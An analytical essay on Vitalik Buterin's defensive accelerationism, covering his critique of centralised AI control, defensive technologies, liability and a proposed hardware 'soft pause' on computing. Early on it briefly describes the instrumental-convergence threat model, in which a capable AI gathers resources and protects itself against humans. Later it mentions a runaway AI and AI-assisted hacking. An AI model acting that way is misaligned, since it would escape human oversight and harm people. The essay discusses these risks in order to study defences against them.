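# Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc) as an alternative to centralised AI control

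## Why Buterin rejects both unrestrained acceleration and central control

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, set it out in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The aim is a world that can withstand dangerous AI, engineered pathogens and cyberattacks because protection is cheap and widely distributed, so that nobody has to give one company, state or world body the power to keep everyone safe. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

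The "acc" in d/acc is a response to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known voice is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a similar manifesto, praising markets and attacking what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Others feared that AI might kill everyone. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of that at 5–10% on average, and his own estimate was about 10%. The dispute seemed to reach a crisis ten days before his essay appeared, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within a week.

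### From the cost of delay to the trouble with rescuers

Buterin agrees with accelerationists that slowing technological progress is harmful, writing that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". He points to life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century, in rich and poor countries alike, that the world wars and China's Great Leap Forward appear only as dips in the upward trend. But he disagrees with Andreessen about where the gains came from. New technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but in Buterin's examples this happened because people deliberately worked toward it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer began to recover. Decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to make solar panels cheap. He doesn't think the profit motive alone would have led to these efforts.

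Smog and ozone loss, however, built up over decades, so people had time to respond. If a technology's first serious failure kills everyone, nobody is left to correct it, which is roughly why Buterin treats AI as an exception. He thinks it may be a new kind of mind that overtakes ours, so he compares it to humans surpassing monkeys and multicellular life surpassing single cells rather than to the printing press or the aeroplane. He fears instrumental convergence, in which almost any goal gives a very capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans both hold those resources and pose a threat. Buterin calls this speculative, but says the arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

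Buterin argues that accepting all of this does not justify giving a strong, careful authority control of AI. He starts from a Chinese proverb about the limits of despotism, that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a brutal ruler had to delegate and could not watch everyone. Modern transport removed much of the protection that distance gave, and AI could let a ruler watch everyone. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, or one for every 200,000 people. A secret police with that ratio would need very few loyal officers. Speaking to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Buterin gave a case from Russia in 2024. The police let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and knock on their doors days or months later. A ruler who needs human soldiers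 also has to offer some justification for a war, and some soldiers refuse orders. Robots don't refuse orders, and a regime with automated armies and surveillance might never fall.

This is why both camps' plans worry Buterin. E/acc supporters who are enthusiastic about military technology assume that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, and he asks whether an e/acc has to be an "America maximalist", betting permanently on one government's morals. People who fear AI propose plans such as a multinational consortium with sole charge of the most advanced systems, or a "pivotal act", in which a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) takes one action to make the world safer and then stops. Buterin objects that such plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. In December 2026, according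 to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he made the same case against relying on one safe laboratory's decisive lead.

Buterin's main example of opaque power is OpenAI's board, whose directors he faults for acting on secret information and refusing to explain themselves. The example fits his argument awkwardly, because the board had the formal power to remove a chief executive but could not enforce its decision, so it was not an authority that nobody could resist. The episode supports a narrower claim, that it is hard to design a small body that people will trust with AI, even when its founders mean well.

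### What the polls can show

Buterin also tested whether people would accept such a body. In November 2023 he ran nine polls, three on each of three platforms. Each asked respondents to suppose that highly advanced AI had to be restricted, and to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a monopoly for one group with a decade's head start. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

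Buterin admits that the samples were small but thinks the uniformity of the results makes up for it. It only partly does. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since nine wins out of nine would happen about once in 512 tries if the public were evenly split and each poll were an independent draw. But people who follow Buterin on social media and care enough to vote probably distrust concentrated power more than most, and all nine polls share that bias. Buterin goes on to use the result to criticise ordinary regulation, but it is weak evidence for that because respondents faced a forced choice and could not pick licences for several competing firms, or unrestricted development. A ten-year delay for everyone would also need someone to enforce it, and the polls left out who that would be.

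Buterin draws two different lessons from these polls. Early in *My techno-optimism*, he worries that the voters underestimate the harm a decade of delay would do. Later, he uses the same votes to warn regulators, and wonders whether banning the most advanced AI research and requiring everything less advanced to be open source might be more popular than licensing. The polls are decent evidence that many people in the technology world would be deeply suspicious of a single AI project, though we can't infer much from them about the wider public.

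### Does easy defence keep people free?

If no one can be trusted with the power to protect everybody, the alternative is to reduce how much protection people need. Buterin therefore wants to shift the offence-defence balance by making attack harder relative to defence. He argues that fewer people die where defence is easy and, more boldly, that free and decentralised government does better there. Two mountainous places illustrate the claim: Switzerland, with its strong cantons and its referendums, and Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia where, in the anthropologist James C. Scott's account, people lived for centuries outside any state. The open Eurasian steppe produced no comparable societies. Buterin also cites the historian Sarah Paine on sea powers and land powers, and suggests that the best position combines easy trade with difficult invasion.

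Defence could support freedom in two ways. First, it could reduce people's need for a protector, who can demand obedience and stay on. Second, it could reduce how often groups must decide whom to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to hunt down superspreaders, and a more secure internet leaves fewer hackers to chase across borders. Buterin saw how badly such decisions can go at Gitcoin Grants, a fund for Ethereum projects that used quadratic funding, in which many small donations attract more matching money than one large one. Some of the biggest winners in its fourth round were Twitter influencers, whom part of the community thought harmful. Buterin proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's grant and, in his words, "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups can generally agree on what to reward, but turn nasty or hand the job to a central board when they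 have to decide whom to punish.

The mechanisms are more persuasive than the map. Afghanistan's mountains have worn out several foreign armies, and the Taliban govern it. Japan had the sea around it and spent two and a half centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. A more systematic check also points the wrong way for Buterin: the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil wars after 1945 broke out more often in mountainous countries, presumably because the terrain that stops an invader also shelters insurgents. Zomia has a further difficulty, which is that people moved to the hills because they wanted to escape states, so the terrain may have collected freedom-loving people more than it made them. Scott thought that his account stopped working around 1945 anyway, once roads, aircraft and telephones let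 states reach the hills. (That last point helps Buterin's case about AI and the faraway emperor, even as it weakens the example.)

Easy defence seems to prevent only the kind of despotism that arises from conquest or the need for a protector. It does nothing about a tyrant who is already inside the community, and much depends on who can afford the defence. Buterin appears to have noticed this. In his follow-up essay of January 2025, *d/acc* (2025), he says that he wants defence as in Switzerland and Zomia, and contrasts it with feudalism, in which lords could build castles to defend themselves but villages could not.

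### Dropping one word at a time

So "defensive" and "decentralised" have to be separate requirements, and in the same follow-up Buterin explains what happens to people who adopt only part of d/acc.

Without its defensive part, d/acc would be effective accelerationism (e/acc) with AI spread among more owners. Power would start out widely distributed, but attackers would still have the advantage, so there would be a constant risk of catastrophe or of a strongman who takes power by promising safety and then keeps it. Spreading AI among many owners also would not protect humans if AIs as a group came to dominate them.

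Buterin argues that defensive acceleration must also be decentralised because a central authority may itself be the source of danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. Governments funded gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, and he says this may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash. Because the origin of the virus is still disputed, the WHO's mistake is stronger evidence for his argument than the possible laboratory origin. But governments also financed and bought many of the vaccines whose speed Buterin praised to 80,000 Hours.

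Without "acceleration", people give up the gains from growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown pulls ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but says it can't work forever. He gave Wiblin what is probably a better reason to doubt that AI could follow the nuclear example. Nuclear inspections could be intrusive because everyone knew what the inspectors were looking for, and the inspections stayed within that narrow purpose, but nobody has found an equally clear line for AI.

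### An older idea, and the problem of sorting

Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of their own principle of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. Buterin points readers to a 2022 paper from the University of Oxford, in which Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues recommend both delaying technologies that raise risk and bringing forward those that lower it, such as defences, safety features and safer substitutes. The 2023 version of d/acc adopted the second recommendation but was vague about the first. By January 2025 Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received, since accelerating good technologies is not enough if superintelligence is a few years away. He added liability rules and a possible pause in computing power to his proposals.

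Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be a technology so cheap and destructive that any civilisation which draws it will almost certainly fall, unless it can police every individual and govern itself globally. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears, which uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He offers it more as an illustration of what such control might involve than as a policy for today. Buterin quotes the passage in *d/acc* as an extreme example of what people accept once they stop caring about decentralisation. The main question between them is whether defences can become good enough. If some attack stays cheap and unstoppable whatever anyone builds, d/acc offers no way out of Bostrom's dilemma.

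Defensive technologies may also be hard to tell from offensive ones, and Buterin grants that any sorting will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring offence and nuclear power as neutral, and says one technology may play different roles over different time spans. He argues that "freedom" has blurry edges too, yet people still use the concept. That's a fair reason to keep the distinction for some technologies, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose technology like AI, which falls between offence and defence.

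In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled the problem more precisely, examining how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. A simplified example shows the same pattern as their model. Suppose a piece of software has 100 hidden flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws when both sides find a tenth of them, 25 when both find half, and 9 again when both find nine tenths. More searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The same tool can therefore favour either side, depending on how much people use it and whether they install the repairs.

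This result undermines any fixed list of good technologies, but it also gives Buterin a reason to favour acceleration, since some fields become safe only after heavy investment. It doesn't apply to every field. Human bodies, for example, can't be patched like software. Persuasion may be an even harder case, because an AI developer can measure whether a message changed someone's mind and train on that, while training a system to protect people from manipulation requires some account of which influences are legitimate.

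### How the two camps received it

Early responses to the essay were unusually warm. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) praised Buterin in the business magazine Fortune within a week of the essay's publication. Wiblin told Buterin that the essay might be the only thing ever to earn approving retweets from both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the danger of extinction. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, opened a programme for companies in the field.

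Wiblin had a theory about why it was so well received. He suspected that trust in authority strongly influences the public argument over whether rogue AI is a real technical danger. In his view, people who fear Big Brother hear every argument about AI risk as an argument for central control, so they deny the risk to avoid that conclusion. Buterin agreed and said that this fear extends well beyond American libertarians, since many people who might accept their own government running the world's AI would not accept a government picked at random from the major powers. Wiblin, who grew up in Australia, also wondered how much of his own trust came from living under a fairly benign state, and Buterin replied that he came from Russia.

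Wiblin also raised a less flattering explanation for the essay's popularity, that it didn't choose a side. Enthusiasts could agree with its claim that technology is good, and worriers with its claim that AI may be an exception, but Buterin left open which consideration should win when they conflict. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more by influencing what people choose to build than by pushing for faster or slower development. This reply is partly convincing, because d/acc does help an engineer decide what to work on, but the 2023 version offered very little guidance to a legislator deciding whether to restrict a frontier model.

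The disagreement with e/acc later became public in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Buterin and Verdon argued for over an hour and a half about whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. According to an account on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, Verdon held that broad acceleration is itself the best antidote to monopoly. He and Buterin fear the same outcome, but Verdon's remedy requires rivals to stay roughly level while everyone speeds up, and Buterin doubts that they would. According to Coinlive's summary, Buterin told Verdon that the AI risk that kept him awake was permanent, inescapable authoritarian control. Coinlive also reported his view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human mental work, would be safer in eight years than in four, and that a four-year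 delay would be worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay would not. He was less sure that humanity has any real ability to choose the slower path.

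## The defensive technologies and how they have fared

If people can't reliably choose a slower path, much depends on the defences they build in the meantime. *My techno-optimism* first divides these into defences in the world of atoms and defences in the world of bits. In the world of atoms, large-scale defence includes infrastructure and anti-missile systems, while small-scale defence is mostly biology. Buterin divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where agreement is easy, such as someone emptying a stranger's digital wallet, and info defence covers cases where it is hard, such as disputes over who is spreading falsehoods.

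Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated of the large-scale defences. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so tools for living without those chains could save many people and would hardly help an attacker. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. It's an awkward example because one company runs it, and when Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units at the front lost their connections too. Solar panels and batteries, which Buterin added in *d/acc*, fit better, since a household that owns them can have electricity without anyone's permission. But only the use of panels is decentralised, since Chinese factories make more than four fifths of them.

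### Clean air and open vaccines

Buterin's model for biological defence is the nineteenth-century waterworks. Engineers took cholera out of the drinking water, which made people safer without requiring them to change their behaviour or report to anyone. He wants to do the same for air, using better filters and ventilation as well as far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. He would detect outbreaks early through wastewater testing and software that scans public reports, then respond with vaccines whose designs are published so that local laboratories can make and check them. He aims to have a vaccine that people can take themselves as a nasal spray within a month of the start of an outbreak.

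Buterin's fund Balvi, which grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins (a joke cryptocurrency) in 2021, has paid for work on nearly all of this. It has funded far-UVC research, air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, the outbreak-detection project EPIWATCH, cheap molecular tests, masks, the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, and research on Long Covid and vaccine injuries. Balvi insists that the projects be open source. For Buterin this is partly about trust, because he regards closed vaccine development as a mild form of central control that lets developers resist public scrutiny.

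*d/acc* shows how defensive technologies might work together in a story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media have already stopped two potential pandemics. A third gets further, and prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. A day after scientists identify the virus's sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most rely on the filters already in their buildings, while those at higher risk use a personal AI assistant that recommends the safest venues. Later, 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is gone within two months.

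Clean air and individual precautions could together stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone. Suppose each case would normally infect 3 others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that are 70% effective, they prevent 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the remaining infections, so each case infects 1.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.87 others. A thousand cases would then fall to about 250 after ten rounds of infection. With clean air alone, each case would still infect 1.5 others, and with precautions alone, 3 × 0.58 = 1.74. The margin is thin, since if only 45% of people took precautions, each case would infect 1.03 others and the outbreak would slowly grow.

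The weakest of these assumptions is probably that clean air halves transmission. In a 2022 laboratory study, Eadie and colleagues found that far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Results were much more modest in a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in four South Australian care homes, published by Shoubridge and colleagues in 2025. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower in the main comparison, which could easily be chance, and about 12% lower in a second analysis of weekly counts. If clean air cut transmission by only 12%, each case in the example would still infect 2.64 others before precautions, and nearly 90% of people would have to take part to stop the outbreak. The trial is too harsh a test of Buterin's idea, because the devices covered only communal areas and residents could catch infections elsewhere. But nobody has yet shown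 that clean air halves transmission in an ordinary town.

Open vaccines have further to go. RaDVaC has published vaccine recipes since 2020, but no controlled trial has tested whether they prevent disease, and large trials cost more than most donors can pay. Governments usually pay for them, but they can withdraw the money. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. This supports Buterin's worry about depending on one authority, but it also shows how much money a decentralised replacement would need.

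### Software that can prove it is safe

Cyber defence needs central authority least, because a well-built security tool works no matter who installs it. Sandboxing confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the machine, and browsers use it for web applications. Secure chips in phones protect secret keys even if an attacker controls everything else on the phone. Buterin's favourite evidence is that hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency are available to anyone who can break into the wallets, yet most of that money has gone unstolen for over a decade.

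Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, let a website keep out bots without learning who its users are. A passport's chip carries data digitally signed by the government. The holder's software can prove that the passport has a valid signature from, say, Portugal, and has not already been registered, without revealing which Portuguese citizen holds it. Buterin's community has used a similar system, Zupass, for event tickets and anonymous votes. The passport version still relies on a central authority, since a government willing to issue false passports could create as many "unique citizens" as it liked.

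Buterin has the most hope for formal verification. A programmer states mathematically what a program must do and writes a proof that it does so, and a computer checks every step. The method is decades old, but few people used it because it took so much work, much of which AI can now do. In a May 2026 essay, translated as *Vitalik* (2026), Buterin describes AI writing fast, barely readable code along with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slower version that people can read. Once users' computers have checked the proof, nobody has to trust the programmer, the AI or an auditor.

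The same essay also describes failures in verified software. Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography, released a library that produced different keys on different machines from the same input, because one component had no complete proof. Researchers also found bugs in a verified compiler, whose proof relied on the false assumption that another program would catch certain errors. Buterin traces most such failures to parts that nobody verified or properties that nobody thought to state.

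He nevertheless expects AI's ability to find flaws to be a temporary danger. He and the browser maker Mozilla argue that a program has only so many flaws, so a defender who finds them all has won. This is the limiting case of the 100-flaw example in the previous section, where more searching eventually helps the defender. Buterin is responding to pessimists who think security will become a spending contest, in which a defender has to pay for more AI searching than the attacker does. His argument is strongest for small, stable programs such as cryptographic libraries. Most software changes every week, and each change can bring new flaws.

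The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026). But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, and an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is unfavourable to Buterin's position because the clearer gain is in the skill attackers need, while defenders mainly need to find flaws, although a working exploit does help them convince a busy maintainer that a flaw is real. The Firefox figure doesn't show how much Mythos improved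 the search for flaws without a count of what older tools would have found.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until people install the fix. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts no permanent advantage for either side, because a company can fix a web application quickly while household gadgets and industrial equipment may never get an update. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on the same blog, expects AI to favour defenders for new software but is less sure about older programs. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, relays a September warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker can risk breaking things, whereas a hospital can't run an experimental agent freely on its live network.

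A case from October shows how little time defenders may have. Researchers using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The maintainers planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). Dan Lorenc, who apologised for releasing fixed versions ahead of schedule, said his team had found the flaw themselves the same night they heard that something was coming. If a capable team with AI needs only a hint to find a flaw, secrecy protects a website for just hours, and its safety depends on automatic updates.

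Other attacks bypass the code. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, during which they deceived people and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. Proofs about software would not have stopped the deception. The theft gives some support to Buterin's preference for decentralisation, because an exchange holds many customers' money in one place, but people who hold their own coins can also be deceived.

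On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies denied any immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still thought businesses should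 adopt the new algorithms quickly.

This matters for d/acc because a security proof protects people only if its assumptions hold. One of Buterin's examples is a computer-checked theorem about the messaging app Signal. It shows that anyone who could break the secrecy of a certain key exchange by eavesdropping could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If the problem turned out to be easy, the theorem would still be true but would no longer show that the exchange is secure. Signal added a quantum-resistant layer in 2023, so its newer messages don't depend on that problem alone. Buterin already wants quantum-resistant signatures for Ethereum. But he describes a difficult transition followed by safety, which fits software flaws better than stolen messages, because later repairs can't protect data that an adversary has already copied.

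### Agreement across a divide

Info defence has no lock to build, since people disagree about what counts as an attack. Buterin's main example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) through which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. A simple vote would let the larger faction win. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. In simplified form, it models each rating as

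rating ≈ *m* + *u* + *n* + (*a* × *b*)

where *m* is the average rating, *u* is how generous this rater tends to be, *a* is the rater's position on a scale of opinion and *b* is the note's position on it. The computer learns these positions from patterns in the ratings, and nobody labels anyone as left or right. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, the term *a* × *b* accounts for most of its support. What remains is *n*, the note's appeal once partisanship is set aside, and X shows the note if *n* is high enough. X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can check the result, although the company still owns the system and could change or close it.

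Slaughter and colleagues examined about 40,000 posts on X in a 2025 study and estimated that Community Notes reduced reposts by about 46% once they were attached. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%, because most of the sharing took place before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that X had left more than 90% of proposed notes unpublished. Some of these were surely poor, but the rule for excluding partisan notes also excludes true ones that a single camp refuses to accept. In 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes, which people still rate. This should help more with speed than with stubborn disagreement.

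Prediction markets offer another way to judge claims without an official referee. Traders buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. During the OpenAI crisis, a market on Altman's future helped Buterin see which of the hourly revelations mattered. He admits that trading is thin on all but the most prominent questions and suggests that AIs could fill the gap. High trading volume can also be misleading. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of the historical trading on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, was wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves. Markets also need an agreed outcome to pay out on, so they are better at forecasting an election than at deciding whether a rumour is fair.

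### Who pays, and who chooses

Markets supply too little of many of these defences because safety is often a public good. Everyone benefits from a pandemic that doesn't happen, including people who paid nothing to prevent it. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen identified this problem within days of the first essay, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). His example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He also observed that Buterin rejects profit as a sufficient guide to technology but never specifies how markets should change.

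Buterin admits that d/acc makes the funding problem worse, since avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways of charging money. In January 2025 he conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary. He wants better funding for public goods, and his latest proposal is called deep funding. It asks jurors to compare two projects' contributions to a third, because people are terrible at judging what a project is worth to humanity. (In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000.) Each juror makes only a small random sample of the comparisons, and anyone may enter an AI model that estimates all the others. The system then combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible. This could direct money to obscure software that thousands of better-known programs depend on.

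Deep funding is a clever way to divide money among projects, but it doesn't raise any. So far the money has come largely from windfalls and philanthropy, including Balvi and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The foundation is funding a computer-checked proof of Signal's software, according to *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a blog post by Runtime Verification, a company that plans to take part. Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme instead backs founders who want to build defensive companies. This market approach suits security software, which has paying customers, better than it suits clean air in a public library, and investors may want the designs kept private. Liability for weak defences could create more customers.

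It is also unclear how long a culture of defensive building could last. Buterin relies heavily on engineers wanting to build protective things and admiring others who do. Religions, markets and democracies have lasted for centuries, so a culture can outlive its founders, but most don't, and this one would have to survive periods when offensive work paid better. Rules that made defence profitable would be more durable than admiration, which brings the argument back to Nielsen's question.

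The best defensive tools of 2026 came from a few companies, which decided who got them first. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing. Their head start lasted only about two months, because Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards. In August, open-source developers, including some who work on Bitcoin, asked AI companies for early access to powerful models so that they could protect their own code (Antipov, 2026, *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще*, "Hackers have the latest AI, defenders have simpler models"). d/acc was therefore still relying for its newest defences on the kind of central protector it is meant to avoid needing.

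Nielsen doubts that open source fully solves this. He argues that technology gives control to toolmakers, and few people have the skill or time to alter the tools they use. He could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he is stuck with what he is given. He thinks a superintelligent assistant might return a little of that control to users, but only a little, because even specifying what one wants takes a lot of skill.

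## Slowing dangerous AI without giving one group control

Cleaning the air in every building and writing proofs for every important program would take many years, and the critics Buterin found most compelling doubted there was enough time. They thought d/acc might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but they expected artificial general intelligence in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They concluded that someone would also have to slow dangerous AI work, with laws that might upset powerful people. *d/acc* describes what Buterin would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away.

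Buterin began with reasons for caution about regulation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety measures before release for models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model). Many opponents called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds would have exempted nearly everyone, probably including Meta's Llama 3. He objected instead that the bill fitted only the technology of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model near the state of the art for $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 had moved some of the cost from training a model to running it. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, but that is roughly what the bill would have counted, so his point stands. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it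 covered only the largest and most expensive models.

Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their militaries and the companies close to them from safety rules.

Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) argues that this sort of caution mistakes the smaller risk for the larger one. Grace, who led the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Buterin cites, thinks that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long. This is a good answer to someone who fears delay, but a weaker one to Buterin, who mostly fears that the people who enforce a halt will keep the power it gives them.

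### Who should pay for the damage

Buterin's first proposal is liability, which lets people harmed by AI sue. It does not rely on a threshold that new technology can make obsolete. Its effect depends largely on whom the law holds responsible.

Buterin likes user liability best, because users decide what an AI does. Liable users would prefer tools that keep checking what their owner wants over autonomous systems that might cause damage they would have to pay for. They would also have less reason to demand surveillance or closed models than a developer worried about strangers' behaviour. One objection is that many users are anonymous or have no money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer can pay, so developers would still compete to offer products that don't get their customers sued. He accepts that user liability isn't enough, and would extend liability to developers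 and to deployers, who offer AI as a service. He describes this as a tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control but must use part of any control they keep for the public's purposes. Open-source developers might escape liability, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

Buterin's most original suggestion is to make owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory with a DNA synthesiser, or a company with a large data centre, would have a reason to secure it. Their spending would help fund the defences that markets neglect. But liability could be harsh on a hospital whose equipment supplier stopped issuing updates years ago.

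None of this deals well with the largest disasters. Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $5 million in expected damages, and it won't spend the $100 million. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, which would make companies pay for the risk while they still can. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court has jurisdiction over whoever caused it. Buterin concedes that liability does nothing about militaries.

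### A chip that needs permission every week

If Buterin decided that liability was too weak, he would want a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He says a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The cut could also decide a fast-moving fight between people and a runaway AI.

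One version would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. Each chip would hold the public keys of three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each body would sign a message every week, and the hardware would keep running only if it received all three signatures.

The message might permit industrial AI hardware to run in a given week, without naming any device. A chip in Texas and a chip in Shenzhen would therefore check for the same signatures, and anyone who had the signatures could pass them on. The three bodies couldn't switch on one data centre and leave the others off. They might still try to give the signatures secretly to a favoured army. To prevent this, Buterin mentions that the hardware could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everyone else could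 copy them. Unlike a law ordering data centres to close, this mechanism couldn't include an exemption for the military.

That guarantee covers only hardware that contains the chip. A government with its own factories could build hardware without the chip. Buterin suggests random inspections, but militaries seldom accept these willingly. The chips would also need quantum-resistant signatures from the start, because anyone who could forge the signatures could keep running AI during a pause.

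Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body halt the world's industrial AI by doing nothing. A UN Security Council veto normally preserves the status quo, but this one would stop the AI used in hospitals, banks and research laboratories along with the dangerous training runs. A body could threaten to withhold its signature until it got something unrelated. It could also miss a signature by accident. If each body independently missed one week in a thousand, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one accidental halt in a year. Accepting any two signatures would reduce that to about one in 6,000, but two bodies could then keep the machines running even if the third saw a disaster coming.

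So the soft pause is partly a form of central control. The three bodies would have more power over AI than any regulator has today, and Buterin doesn't say who would choose them. But their power would be narrow. None of them could use the keys to read anyone's data, give a friend a better model or build a superintelligence, and Buterin's main objection to central control is that one group gains abilities everyone else lacks. The bigger compromise is probably the scheme's reliance on concentrated chipmaking. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and the scheme would be much harder to enforce if chipmaking were as decentralised as d/acc's supporters would like.

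### How much time it would buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a 10-fold cut in capacity would undo 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months of growth, and a 100-fold cut would undo 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years of growth.

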